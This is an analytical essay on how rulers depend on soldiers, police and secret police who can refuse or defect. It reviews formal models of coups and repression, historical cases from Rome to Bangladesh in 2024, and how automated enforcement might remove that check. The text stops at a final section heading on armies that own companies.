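# Rulers' dependence on soldiers and police, and what automated enforcement would remove

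## Why rulers need armed people, and what those people can withhold

The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome could drive his harmless subjects like beasts, but had to lead his mamelukes (slave soldiers) or praetorian guard (household troops) "like men, by their opinion". A sultan could use his mamelukes to frighten everyone else, but he had no second army to frighten the mamelukes. If he raised one, he would have to lead it by its opinion too.

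Rulers have always depended on their security forces, meaning the soldiers, police, secret police and militias who use or threaten force for them. Under a dictatorship, much of what these forces do is repression, which means using force, arrests, surveillance or threats to stop people from opposing the ruler. Machines already do part of this work, and better AI would let them do more. Whether that frees the ruler from relying on people depends on what he needs them for and what they can withhold from him.

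Hume noted that a tyrant is a single man whose bodily force "can reach but a small way". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* summarizes Thomas Hobbes's argument, from the previous century, that nobody is strong enough to be safe in his sleep from others acting together. People therefore fear a tyrant because they expect others to carry out his orders, not because of his own strength. Each guard likewise obeys partly because he expects the other guards to obey. This keeps a ruler fairly safe if one guard refuses an order, but does little to protect him if a whole regiment refuses.

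Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, estimated that a ruler needs slightly more than 2 uniformed police per 1,000 inhabitants in a generally orderly country such as the United States, and as many as 20 members of the security forces per 1,000 where they must keep order by force, as in Northern Ireland. In a country of ten million, that is between about 20,000 and 200,000 people, far more than any ruler can know personally. Quinlivan made the calculation for Syria, where the group the ruling Asad family trusted was its own religious minority, the Alawites, about 12 percent of the population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have supplied 13.7 members per 1,000 inhabitants. Adding every man in his forties would have raised the figure to 18.4, still short of 20.

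Nearly two centuries before Hume, the French writer Étienne de la Boétie, in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, dismissed the guards at the palace gate as mostly ceremonial. He thought more Roman emperors had been killed by their own archers than saved by them. In his view, a chain of profit kept a tyrant in power. Five or six men had the tyrant's ear, six hundred profited under those six, six thousand under the six hundred, and so on down. Hume's "opinion" can include this motive, since it covers the belief that one benefits from the present government. But Hume denied that reward could come first, because nobody expects a ruler to pay him unless he already expects other people to obey that ruler.

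### What soldiers can do to the man they protect

Political scientists use the term "rents" for the pay, privileges, businesses or immunities that security forces receive beyond what it would cost to hire them for ordinary work. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik 2012) compares the companies run by the Egyptian and Syrian armies with the *donativa*, the gifts that Roman emperors gave the praetorians and the army in return for support against rivals and the Senate. Pay is called an efficiency wage when it is so high that soldiers would lose more by turning on the ruler than they could expect to gain. The term comes from economics, where it describes firms paying above the market rate so that their workers have something to lose.

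Rulers pay rents because they face a moral hazard. The people they arm for protection can use the same weapons to remove them. Omar al-Bashir of Sudan is a clear example. In 2013, according to LSE's *General Mohamed Hamdan Dagolo Hemedti* (2019), he turned the troops of Hemedti, a Darfur militia leader, into a separate force called the Rapid Support Forces, and he reportedly called Hemedti "my protector". In April 2019 Hemedti played a key role in removing him, according to The Conversation's *Sudan created a paramilitary force to destroy government threats*.

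Soldiers can bring a ruler down by refusing an order to use force, without necessarily acting against the ruler. In August 2024 Sheikh Hasina, who had governed Bangladesh for fifteen years, imposed a curfew to stop mass protests. According to the Reuters article *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024), her army chief, a relative of hers by marriage, met his generals on a Sunday evening and decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. He informed her office, and she fled to India the next day.

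Some of the pressure on the army chief came from junior officers. Witnesses told the UN human rights office (OHCHR) that these officers had informed him at a large meeting on August 3 that they did not want to shoot at protesters (*Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests*, 2025). The police shot and killed many people on the day Hasina fled, while the army largely stood by. OHCHR estimates that as many as 1,400 people may have died over the course of the protests. The army's refusal was enough to bring down the government without the police also refusing, but most of the deaths had already happened by then.

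Defection goes further than refusal because soldiers leave the ruler's side, whether by deserting, joining protesters or taking power. When protests escalated in Yemen in spring 2011, General Ali Mohsen joined the resistance and members of his division followed him. They then fought loyalist troops whose main commander was the president's son, as the Belfer Center's *Why some, not all, Middle East militaries stand by their leaders* describes. When an army refuses orders, the ruler loses his protection against the crowd, and when it defects, he can also face a heavily armed enemy.

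Refusing and leaving are harder to separate in practice than in a definition. Albrecht and Ohl (2016), in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty*, give soldiers three options when a ruler orders them to suppress unrest: stay loyal, resist by fighting for the challenger or staging a coup, or "exit" by remaining in the barracks or going into exile. Exit therefore includes both soldiers who merely refuse and those who leave for good. The World's *Unmaking modern strategy* (2022) presents a scheme by Eric Hundman in which soldiers may defy an order, refine it to suit conditions on the spot, obey it grudgingly or leave the military. Soldiers can thus hold back effort without refusing an order. For example, a patrol that sets out an hour late may give a crowd time to reach its destination.

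Rulers want an army's protection without the danger of a coup. Quinlivan defined coup-proofing as the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup. He found that the regimes in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria used much the same methods. They gave sensitive posts to people tied to them by family, tribe or sect, built an armed force parallel to the regular army, and had several security agencies watch the army and each other. They also encouraged technical expertise among regular officers, and spent heavily on all of these measures. The methods seemed to work. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Asad, who seized power in November 1970, still ruled when Quinlivan wrote in 1999.

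Holger Albrecht is more sceptical in *The Myth of Coup-proofing* (2015). His data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 show that coups became less frequent, but rulers also stayed in office longer, and the risk of a coup during a ruler's tenure remained high. On this reading, coup-proofing gives a ruler more time in office. Al-Bashir's experience is consistent with this. The Rapid Support Forces were the kind of parallel force that coup-proofing prescribes, and they protected him for about six years.

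A ruler can also try to avoid ever having to call the army by stopping opponents from organizing, which is known as preventive repression. Dragu and Przeworski (2018) argue in *Preventive Repression* that authoritarian leaders keep power primarily this way, through specialized security agencies. Bangladesh tried this in late July 2024, between two waves of protest, when police and paramilitaries, with the army's help, arrested large numbers of people to prevent further demonstrations. The protests resumed anyway, and Hasina then needed soldiers. Svolik calls soldiers the dictator's "repressive agent of last resort", because police and internal security agencies lack the numbers, equipment and training to put down an uprising of several tens of thousands.

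### The check and the payment

Discussions of a ruler's dependence on his guards usually conflate the check they place on him with the benefits he gives them. The check exists because armed agents may refuse orders or switch sides. He gives them benefits to prevent this, and Svolik's theory treats those benefits as something the two sides bargain over. But you can infer little about the strength of the check from the size of the benefits, or the reverse.

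Svolik contrasts Tunisia and Syria in 2011. Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had kept his army small, badly equipped and out of politics. It had few privileges to defend, and when protests overwhelmed his police, it deserted him within a week or two. Svolik writes that the army chief defied an order to help the police, but whether Ben Ali ever gave that order is disputed. Syria's army held. Its Alawite officers had been favoured for decades and had reason to fear that all Alawites would fall with the regime, which gave them a strong incentive to fight on.

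Sectarian loyalty and fear explain a good part of the obedience in Syria, so it would be hasty to conclude that money buys it. A guard can be well paid and never refuse an order in his whole career, and a soldier can refuse for reasons unrelated to pay. A conscript on pocket money, for example, may refuse to shoot into a crowd, whatever anyone offers him.

Besides paying soldiers, rulers can use surveillance and punishment to keep them from refusing orders. In one small country during the same uprisings, according to the Belfer Center piece, commanders could watch their soldiers so closely and punish insubordination so readily that subordinates had little room to act on any wish for reform. Payments can also continue after the original reason for them is gone. Hosni Mubarak in Egypt and Bashar al-Asad in Syria both inherited armies that were already politically indispensable and had the privileges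 that came with that position. An army that owns companies is unlikely to give them up because the president has found a cheaper way to disperse protesters.

The public pays, directly or indirectly, for the rents that soldiers and police extract, and would be glad to be rid of those rents. But their power to refuse orders is also a check on rulers, and sometimes it is the last thing that can prevent the massacre of a crowd. The public does not control this check. It protects people only when the interests or scruples of the armed happen to agree with theirs, and soldiers who can abandon a tyrant can also abandon any other ruler or seize power themselves.

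Commanders who abandon a ruler may later seek power themselves. In Sudan, Hemedti helped to remove a dictator and then backed the army's coup against the civilian-military government that followed, according to Middle East Eye's *Who is Hemeti?*. By April 2023, his force and the army were fighting each other for control of the country, as DW's *Unpacking Sudan clashes* (2023) reported. Egypt's generals let Mubarak fall in 2011. Neu (2018) writes that they then appointed themselves to oversee the transition, took over legislative powers, and in July 2013 seized power from Mohamed Morsi, the elected president.

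Sometimes the threat of a coup is enough to remove a leader. In Cuba in 1936, President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that would have expanded the army's role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him. The obvious alternative was a coup, and Congress impeached Gómez. Military intervention of this kind is not rare. By the count in Svolik's *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (2012), the military was directly or indirectly involved in about 30 percent of authoritarian governments between 1946 and 2008, and soldiers took part in removing or installing roughly two of every three Latin American leaders.

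Democracies face a version of this problem too. *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* (Braver 2026) describes a contradiction in American officers' professional code, which requires them to obey lawful orders, so that the military stays under civilian control, but also to disobey unethical ones, to guard against civilians who would misuse it. An army that could not disobey would never stage a coup, but it would also do whatever the next president wanted.

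### Degrees of automation

Automated enforcement is surveillance, policing or armed force in which machines do work that people used to do, with or without human supervision. The term covers both a camera that recognizes faces and a drone that kills without human approval, but these leave a ruler in very different positions.

Automated surveillance replaces informers and clerks. It intercepts calls, matches faces and flags messages, but people still have to make the arrests. In Bangladesh, the intelligence services used surveillance to support the mass arrests of July 2024, which police, paramilitaries and soldiers carried out. Automated surveillance therefore leaves police and soldiers with most of their power to refuse orders, but if it stops a protest from forming, they never receive the orders they might have refused.

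Machines steered by people, such as remotely piloted armed drones, separate the operator from the weapon. The operator can still refuse an order, but there may be one operator in place of a platoon, he is far from the crowd, and a supervisor can see everything on his screen.

When a machine selects a target and uses force on its own, no person is involved at that moment who could refuse. People still write the software, repair the machines and supply them with fuel and ammunition. Automated enforcement is partial if it still needs some people to operate, maintain, supply or program it. This includes machines that pick their own targets, unless other machines do all the remaining work.

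Partial automation could change a ruler's position long before machines replace every soldier and police officer. On Quinlivan's figures for Syria, the Alawites could not have filled a force of 20 per 1,000 people. If machines cut the need to 2 per 1,000, about one in seven Alawite men aged 20 to 39 would have been enough, and the Asads would have needed no one else. Saddam Hussein's tribe made up about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population, so if he had relied only on its men of that age, each guard would have had to control some 7,000 people. Even a ruler who could rely on relatives alone would still depend on people who might refuse orders; Hasina's army chief was a relative of hers. The few who remain would also be harder to replace than a rifleman, and might demand more in return.

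This leaves two questions, which may have different answers. The first is whether automation ends the check on rulers by leaving nobody who could refuse orders or switch sides. The second is whether it ends the payment or only changes who receives it.

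## What formal models say armed agents cost a ruler

Political scientists build a formal model by inventing a small game. They list the players, what each can do and what each gains from every outcome. Then they work out what each player would choose if all of them made their best choice given what the others chose. Such games leave out most of what happens in a real regime, but they make it easy to see which assumption produces which result.

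Until fairly recently, most modellers gave the army no choices. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, note that researchers typically treated the military as a "perfect agent" of some social group, such as the rich. Koren and Mukherjee (2020), in *Civil Dissent and Repression*, find that scholars similarly assume police behaviour directly reflects the regime's decisions, and so rarely study the two separately. A perfect agent costs a ruler only its wages, but when soldiers can make their own choices, he also has to pay them not to turn on him.

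### How much army a ruler can afford to have

Svolik's *Contracting on Violence* (2013) models a government that faces a mass threat from the people it keeps out of power. Only the army can defeat such a threat.

Knowt's study notes *Contracting on Violence* describe a model in which the government decides how much to give the army without knowing exactly how large the threat will be. The army wins with probability r/(r + R), where r is the army's resources and R is the size of the threat. An army that matches the threat therefore wins half the time, and one three times as strong wins three-quarters of the time. Increasing r also raises the army's chance of success in a coup.

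The two sides have a deal on policy as well. The government would always like to follow its preferred policy, but the deal allows this only in some circumstances, and the generals cannot reliably tell when those circumstances hold. For example, the deal might let the government cut the military budget only when revenue falls. The generals see the cut but cannot check the accounts. They can accept it or stage a coup, which could fail and leave them imprisoned or executed.

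When the threat from the crowd is small, the army gets few resources, a coup is not worth trying, and the government does as it likes. Svolik calls this perfect political control. He also applies the term to somewhat larger threats, where the government deliberately keeps the army too weak for a coup even though the threat would justify a stronger one. Tunisia's presidents kept their army weak for this reason. They used it against internal opposition only a few times, during a general strike in 1978 and riots in 1984 and 2008, and sent it straight back to barracks. When some officers tried to take part in the ruling party's congress in 1979, President Habib Bourguiba stayed away and dismissed his defence minister. The army's weakness left President Ben Ali exposed to the mass protests that drove him from power in 2011.

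With a larger threat, the government has to build an army that could plausibly overthrow it. The two then engage in what Svolik calls brinkmanship bargaining. The government tests how far it can depart from the deal, the army threatens to intervene, and sometimes one of them pushes too far, although both would rather avoid a coup. In 1998 Pakistan's army chief, Jehangir Karamat, proposed a national security council that would give the army a permanent say in security affairs, which he took to include the economy and internal stability. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, who had won a landslide the year before, forced Karamat to resign. By 1999 Sharif was less popular, and Pakistan had just lost the Kargil War with India. When he tried to dismiss the next army chief, Pervez Musharraf, the army deposed him.

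When the threat is very large, the government needs the army so badly that it concedes whatever the generals ask. This is military tutelage, and Svolik's example is Cuba in the 1930s. The dictator Gerardo Machado had begun to use the army against political allies with whom he had previously compromised, which made him depend on it even more. Fulgencio Batista, the army chief, later had President Miguel Mariano Gómez impeached. Gómez's successor, Federico Laredo Brú, did not challenge the army for the rest of the decade.

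Once an army is strong enough to stage a coup, coups should become rarer as it grows stronger, because a greater chance of success lets it deter cheating with fewer coups. Suppose a government gains 1 by cheating on the deal and loses 5 in a successful coup. An army that would win half its coups has to answer a suspicious policy with a coup 40 percent of the time to make cheating unprofitable, because 0.4 × 0.5 × 5 = 1. An army that would win nine coups in ten has to do so only about 22 percent of the time. Coups should therefore be most common at intermediate levels of threat, just above the point where the army becomes able to stage one.

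A country without coups may therefore have an army that gets nothing or one that gets everything, so a count of coups doesn't show how much a ruler gives the army.

Svolik tested the prediction with data on how authoritarian leaders came to power and lost it. According to Knowt, he covered 738 leaders in 139 countries between 1946 and 2002. The military was involved in the entry of 291 of them and the exit of 248. Nobody records the size of a latent threat, so he used economic inequality as a proxy. Military intervention first became more likely as inequality rose and then less likely, as the model predicts. The pattern held for different measures of inequality and of intervention, with controls for income, growth, trade, oil and ore exports, ethnic divisions and war.

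Inequality is a rough proxy for the threat of a mass uprising, and Svolik had to estimate many of the missing inequality figures from neighbouring years or by statistical imputation. Communist parties' control of their generals may also explain why armies at the low end of the curve stayed out of politics, whatever the size of that threat. Communist regimes were the most equal in the data, and Svolik writes that those of Eastern Europe kept firm political control of their armies for most of their existence.

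McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, dispute the idea that an army strong enough to protect a state must also endanger it. Officers who overthrow a government must then defeat the opponent it was facing, so the stronger that opponent is, the less they gain from a coup. Their argument concerns mainly external threats, but an uprising could have a similar effect. Their model and Svolik's both predict few coups when the threat is very large, but the ruler has to give up more in Svolik's, where the army does not rebel because it already has what it wanted. In McMahon and Slantchev's, it does not rebel because it does not want to take on the ruler's problems. Syria's officers in 2011 fit either explanation, since they had both privileges to keep and an enemy to fear.

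### What it takes to prevent a coup

In Svolik's model, coups happen because the army cannot see whether the government is cheating. In the published version of Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni's *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (2010), coups happen even though no information is hidden, because some promises are not believable.

The players are a rich elite, a majority of poorer citizens, and soldiers, whom the elite recruits from among the citizens. The elite begins in power and wants to prevent democracy, because the citizens would then tax it to pay for public services. It has three options. It can do without an army and let democracy arrive. It can build an army and pay an efficiency wage that prevents a coup. Or it can build an army, pay it little or nothing, and accept the risk of a coup.

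Soldiers compare their wage with what a coup would bring. Call γ the chance that a coup succeeds, m a soldier's yearly income if the army rules, and a the yearly income of an ordinary citizen in a democracy, which is what a soldier goes back to if the coup fails. The discount factor β, a number below 1, measures how much people value next year compared with this year. The soldiers stay loyal to the elite if their wage w satisfies

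w ≥ βγm + β(1 − γ)a.

With a = 1, m = 3 and β = 0.9, the elite has to pay at least 1.08 if a coup would succeed one time in ten, and at least 1.44 if it would succeed three times in ten. A rival force or a network of informers that cuts the chance of success from three in ten to one in ten therefore reduces the wage bill by a quarter, before counting the cost of the rival force or the informers.

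In the model, halving the army saves the ruler much less than half its cost. Military rulers would tax as much as they could and divide the proceeds among themselves, so m roughly doubles when the army shrinks by half. A hundred soldiers paid 1.44 each cost 144. Fifty soldiers, each of whom could hope for 6 after a coup, would need 2.25 each, or 112.5 in total. Half the army therefore costs about 78 percent as much, provided that fifty soldiers are as likely to succeed in a coup as a hundred. It is an open question whether they are, and it matters for any ruler who hopes that machines will let him manage with a small guard.

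Suppose now that repression fails and the citizens take power. They inherit an army that they cannot disband straight away. They do not need it, since its only job in the basic model was to hold them down, and the soldiers know that the citizens will disband it at the first opportunity. A new democracy could offer the soldiers good pay for the next twenty years, but once the danger of a coup had passed it would have every reason to stop paying, and nobody could force it to continue. Soldiers therefore count only the money they get now. To prevent a coup, this year's wage has to satisfy

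w ≥ βγ(m − a)/(1 − β).

With the same numbers and a one-in-ten chance that a coup succeeds, the democracy has to pay a soldier 1.8, two-thirds more than the elite had to pay. A soldier who stays loyal gives up a one-in-ten chance of earning 2 extra every year from next year on, and the democracy has to compensate him for that in a single payment. The elite can spread its payments over time because it will still need the army next year, and the soldiers believe that it will.

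If a coup had a three in ten chance of succeeding, the democracy would have to pay each soldier 5.4 to prevent one. It can't afford that, since even a military government that taxed as heavily as possible and spent everything on its soldiers could pay them only 3 each. So the soldiers attempt a coup, although both sides would be better off if the citizens kept paying and the soldiers didn't revolt. In this example, a new democracy can prevent a coup attempt only if the chance of success is below about one in six.

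A foreign enemy can make a new democracy more likely to survive, because citizens who need an army to defend the country can credibly promise to keep paying for one. Inequality makes a new democracy less likely to survive. It makes democracy more expensive for the elite, who are then more willing to build an army, and it makes going back to civilian life less attractive to soldiers, who are then harder for a new democracy to buy off. Oil and minerals also make coups against democracies more likely, because there is more to seize. They could strengthen or weaken the elite's own regime, because the elite has more money for soldiers but the soldiers have more reason to take all of it.

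In the basic model, the elite never chooses an army that it does not pay properly, because such an army attempts a coup at once. If the coup fails, the elite gets democracy anyway, and if it succeeds, the elite gets a military government that taxes it heavily. Acemoglu and colleagues extended the model to explain regimes that did leave themselves open to their own armies, such as the Egyptian monarchy that Nasser's officers overthrew. They added safe years, in which neither a coup nor a transition to democracy is possible, and dangerous years, in which either could happen. The elite can then gain some time with an unpaid army, whose soldiers serve because they are waiting for a dangerous year. This works only if dangerous years are rare enough for the elite to gain a worthwhile amount of time, but frequent enough for soldiers to enlist.

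Soldiers in the model can sit out a crackdown without attempting a coup, but they never do. A soldier who refuses loses this year's wage and lives next year in a new democracy, where his prospects are worth exactly what a coup would have been worth a year earlier, so he would have been at least as well off staging the coup. Yet the army in Bangladesh did sit out the crackdown in August 2024, and its chief did not take power for himself when Hasina fled. Either such armies expect more from a new government than the model allows, or the junior officers were not motivated by pay.

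The model makes two other simplifications. One commander decides for the whole army, so soldiers never have to guess what the others will do. Plotters whose coup fails become ordinary citizens and lose only the chance of a better income. A ruler who can shoot failed plotters could pay a lower wage than the formula gives.

### Guards who work for themselves

Many security agents who cheat a ruler do so by spending time and money meant for his protection on getting more for themselves, and never plan a coup. Dragu and Przeworski model this behavior in the secret police and similar services that carry out preventive repression.

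The ruler has wealth of 1. He spends B of it on protection and promises his agents a share s of the remaining 1 − B. The agents then divert d of the protection budget to their own purposes. The ruler survives with probability p = B − d, so whatever they divert lowers his chances by the same amount. If he falls, he and the agents both get nothing.

In what Dragu and Przeworski call politics, the agents use their position to gain influence, and what they gain comes out of the ruler's pocket. Take the simplest case, in which diverting d raises their share from s to s + d. Their expected payoff is then

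(B − d) × (s + d) × (1 − B).

By this point the agents can no longer change 1 − B, so they maximize the product of the other two terms. Each unit they divert moves from the first term to the second, so the sum of the two stays at B + s. Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. If s is smaller than B, the agents divert until the terms are equal, which happens at d = (B − s)/2. If s is at least as large as B, any diversion would increase the difference between the terms, so the agents divert nothing.

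The ruler can work this out in advance. He gains nothing by offering a share above B, because equality is enough to keep his agents honest. Offering less saves him little. If s is below B, his chance of survival and the agents' final share both end up at (B + s)/2. Call that number x. His payoff is x(1 − x)(1 − B), which grows with x as long as x is below one half. For any budget up to one half he therefore wants x as large as it can be, and that means s = B. (With a budget above one half he can expect at most 1/8, which turns out to be worse.)

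Substituting s = B into the ruler's payoff gives B(1 − B)². This is highest at B = 1/3, where its slope, (1 − B)(1 − 3B), reaches zero. In equilibrium, B = s = p = 1/3. The ruler's expected payoff is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, or about 0.148. The agents' expected payoff is half as much, 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27.

The ruler gives up more than half his wealth, a third for protection and another two-ninths for the agents' share, and he still falls two times in three. The agents' share is a rent he pays so that they will spend the protection budget on protection. If he kept the budget at one third but offered no share, they would divert half of it. His expected payoff would drop from 8/54 to 5/54, and theirs from 4/54 to 1/54. If they had no way to divert anything, as might be true of machines, he would have no reason to offer them a share.

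Corruption differs from politics in this model because the agents enrich themselves without reducing the ruler's take, for example by extorting shopkeepers. Dragu and Przeworski nevertheless find that the ruler and the agents are both worse off when the agents can choose between politics and corruption than when politics is the only way to cheat. The ruler is also less likely to survive.

A small change to the arithmetic shows how this can happen, though it is only an illustration. Suppose each unit the agents divert brings them one unit in bribes, which they enjoy for as long as the ruler lasts. A unit spent on influence would bring them only 1 − B, because it wins them a larger share of a total of that size, so they will always prefer bribes. Because this temptation is stronger, the ruler must now make s(1 − B), rather than s alone, as large as B to keep them honest. His best option is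 to cut his own protection to B = 1/4 and offer s = 1/3.

| | Spent on protection | Agents' share of the rest | Diverted | Chance ruler survives | Ruler expects | Agents expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics only, no share offered | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.093 | 0.019 |
| Politics only, equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.148 | 0.074 |
| Bribes possible, agents kept honest | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
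| Bribes possible, agents live off them | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

The agents would gain if they could credibly promise not to take bribes, but they cannot. In the third row they take no bribes, yet both sides are worse off than if bribery had been impossible. In the last row, the ruler doubles the security budget, pays his agents no share and lets them live off the public. He does exactly as well as the ruler who keeps his agents honest, which may be why so many rulers tolerate agents who live off the public.

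The last row also has the largest budget of the four and a lower chance of survival than the politics equilibrium. *Strength in Numbers?* reaches a similar result with a separate model, in which higher security spending goes with lower repressive capacity when corruption and other agency problems in the security services increase. Researchers who use spending or headcount to measure how well a regime can repress may thus rank some of the weakest regimes among the strongest.

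Dragu and Przeworski's agents can steal and scheme, but in the simple version worked through here they cannot refuse an order or take the ruler's place. The ruler's chance of survival also rises steadily with what he spends on protection, which probably overstates how well preventive repression works. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, describe a model by Kricheli and colleagues in which repression makes protest rarer but more dangerous to the ruler when it happens. People who protest despite harsh repression signal how strongly they oppose the regime, and others draw conclusions from that. A ruler whose secret police have prevented protest for years may therefore still face a crowd that only the army can stop.

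### Guards who would rather not shoot

The agents in the models so far have no objection to shooting people, and they repress to gain money or power. Scott Tyson's *The Agency Problem Underlying Repression* (2018) is about agents who may be not only greedy but also unwilling to repress.

A policeman who is reluctant to shoot needs more confidence in the ruler's survival before he will fire on a crowd. As a rough example, suppose he gains 10 by firing if the ruler survives and loses 10 if the ruler falls, because a new government puts him on trial. If he stays in the barracks, he gets 0. With no scruples, he fires if he thinks the ruler has at least an even chance of surviving. If guilt over shooting subtracts 4 whatever happens afterwards, he needs to think the chance is at least 70 percent. If guilt subtracts 12, he refuses even when he is sure the ruler will survive.

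The ruler's chance of surviving depends in turn on how many policemen fire. If each man expects the others to obey, he thinks the ruler will probably survive, and all but the most reluctant obey. Even the unscrupulous stay in barracks if they expect the others to hold back, because the ruler then seems likely to fall. A rumour could therefore change whether a unit obeys, even if its pay stays the same. Hume held that people fear a tyrant because each presumes that others will obey him. The same is true of the tyrant's own men, and any model in which one commander decides for everybody omits this effect.

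The ruler can try to pay men enough to overcome their scruples. The man with a cost of 12 would fire for a reward a little above 12 if he were certain the ruler would win, and for 14.4 if he thought the ruler had a 90 percent chance. But a ruler can rarely tell who has scruples, and an army pays by rank. If everyone gets the same reward, it has to be large enough to persuade the most reluctant man the ruler needs, so the others get more than they would have required. Some of the pay that looks like a response to soldiers' greed may therefore be due to the reluctance of others. Some men may also refuse any reward, in which case the ruler has to replace them.

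Egorov and Sonin (2011) study the competence a ruler gives up when he chooses men who are unlikely to betray him. Gehlbach and colleagues write in their review that a dictator's capacity to defend himself is limited because his lieutenants might betray him. Competent lieutenants are the most dangerous, because they can tell which plots are likely to work.

Suppose that one plotter in five is strong enough to win, and that a lieutenant gains 10 by joining a winner and loses 10 by joining a loser. A dull lieutenant cannot tell strong plotters from weak ones, so he would lose 6 on average by joining one and stays loyal. A sharp lieutenant can tell, so he waits for a strong plotter and gains 10. A ruler who fears treachery will therefore prefer the dull lieutenant, even though he is worse at detecting plots. The regimes that Quinlivan studied partly avoided this problem by giving relatives the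 sensitive posts and keeping the skilled officers under watch.

A ruler can also betray his agents. In the arithmetic above, he pays the share or reward he promised, but no court can make a dictator keep his word. Gehlbach and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coalition game in which any group of members can throw out the rest if it has more power than they do, and those who remain divide the spoils. Suppose four members have power 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest cannot beat the other three together, who have 12, but he can beat any two of them, so any two who joined him in throwing out the third could expect him to throw them out later. The three weaker members are safe with one another because none of them can beat the other two, so they throw out the strongest first.

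The paper that introduced this game suggests that it fits the fate of Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's feared security chief, whom the other Soviet leaders eliminated after Stalin's death. A security chief who understands the game will want his reward now, in a form that nobody can take back, or will try to make himself too useful to remove. Either way, the ruler gives up more than he would if the chief could trust his promises.

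### Self-interest, and what happens when the ruler falls

The results of these models depend mainly on the assumptions that agents care only about their own payoff and that they lose it if the ruler falls.

Because the models assume that guards are self-interested, there is always a wage or a share that will keep them loyal, as long as the ruler can afford it. Real officers may defend a regime for less than the models predict if they believe in it or fear for their sect. Others cannot be had at any affordable wage, like the policeman who refuses even when he is sure the ruler will survive. The models therefore help explain why rulers from the Roman emperors to Egypt's presidents let soldiers grow rich, but they explain little about why well-paid soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot and so check a ruler's power.

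The assumption that agents fall with the ruler matters most in Dragu and Przeworski's game, where agents are restrained only by the risk that weakening the ruler poses to their own income. If they could keep a quarter of their income after his fall, he would have to offer them a share of at least B + 1/3 to stop them diverting anything. A ruler who spent a third of his wealth on protection would then owe them two-thirds of the rest. If they could keep half, no share would be enough, because the required payment would exceed everything he has left.

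Real security forces differ widely in how much they stand to lose if the ruler falls. Syria's Alawite officers expected to fall with the Asads, while Egypt's generals outlasted Mubarak. The soldiers in Acemoglu and colleagues' model are in between, since they lose their jobs when the elite loses power but can go home unharmed. A ruler who wants cheap and reliable guards should therefore choose people who could not survive without him, and make sure everyone knows what they have done for him. Such guards also have a strong reason to keep shooting after an army that expected to survive his fall would have stopped.

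## What rulers have paid their forces, and what happened when pay failed

### Roman gifts and the auction of AD 193

Roman emperors paid openly for loyalty with cash gifts called donatives. Augustus, the first emperor, left each man of the Praetorian Guard 250 denarii (1,000 sesterces) in his will, according to TheCollector's *The Day the Praetorians Sold the Roman Empire*, and almost every emperor after him gave the guard something when he took power. The senator Cassius Dio reports in *Roman History* (1927 edition) that the joint emperors Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus, who came to power in AD 161, gave the guard about 20,000 sesterces a man. An ordinary legionary then earned about 1,200 sesterces a year.

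At the end of 192, conspirators killed the emperor Commodus, who had indulged the praetorian guard. Herodian writes in *History of the Roman Empire* (1961 edition) that they hid the death from the guards by wrapping the body in bed linen and having two slaves carry it past the sentries as laundry. Their candidate, Pertinax, went to the guards' camp and promised 12,000 sesterces a man. The treasury held one million sesterces, enough for 83 men, so he sold Commodus's statues, horses and furniture to raise the rest, and Cassius Dio writes that he paid in full.

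The guards killed Pertinax 87 days into his reign, even though he had paid their donative. He had stopped them from plundering, and he had told the senate, with many soldiers listening, that he had given them as much as Marcus and Lucius had, which the soldiers knew to be false. Laetus, the guard's commander, had meanwhile begun killing soldiers and pretending that the emperor had ordered it. A list of donatives would make Pertinax look like a ruler who kept his side of the bargain, but it would omit the licence to rob, which his soldiers had come to count as part of their pay.

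Two men then bid for the throne. Pertinax's father-in-law, Sulpicianus, was inside the camp, the rich senator Didius Julianus stood at the gate, and soldiers carried the offers between them. Sulpicianus offered up to 20,000 sesterces a man. Julianus shouted 25,000, showed the sum on his fingers, and warned the soldiers that Sulpicianus might avenge Pertinax. The historian Barthold Niebuhr could not believe that such an auction took place, but Cassius Dio attended the senate in Rome that same night, according to a reference article on the classics website Perseids.

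Julianus ruled for 66 days. According to Coin World's *Year of Five Emperors*, he never paid the 25,000 sesterces he had offered each praetorian. Cassius Dio gives other reasons for his fall. Three provincial commanders rebelled, each with three legions, and the praetorians had lived too comfortably to be much use against them. The praetorians were also exhausted by constant work on the city's defences and frightened by the approach of the nearest rebel, Septimius Severus. Severus wrote to them that they would come to no harm if they gave up Pertinax's killers and kept the peace. They accepted, and the senate condemned Julianus to death.

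Severus's own troops then demanded 10,000 sesterces each, because they believed that any army entering Rome under arms had a right to that sum. Cassius Dio writes that he satisfied them with 1,000. Herodian blamed him for teaching soldiers to covet money. On his deathbed in 211, Severus told his two sons to get along with each other, "enrich the soldiers, and scorn all other men", words that Cassius Dio claims to report exactly. Severus had ruled for more than seventeen years, but it is hard to tell how much of that he owed to generosity to his soldiers, since he had also beaten every rival in battle.

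### Armies that own companies

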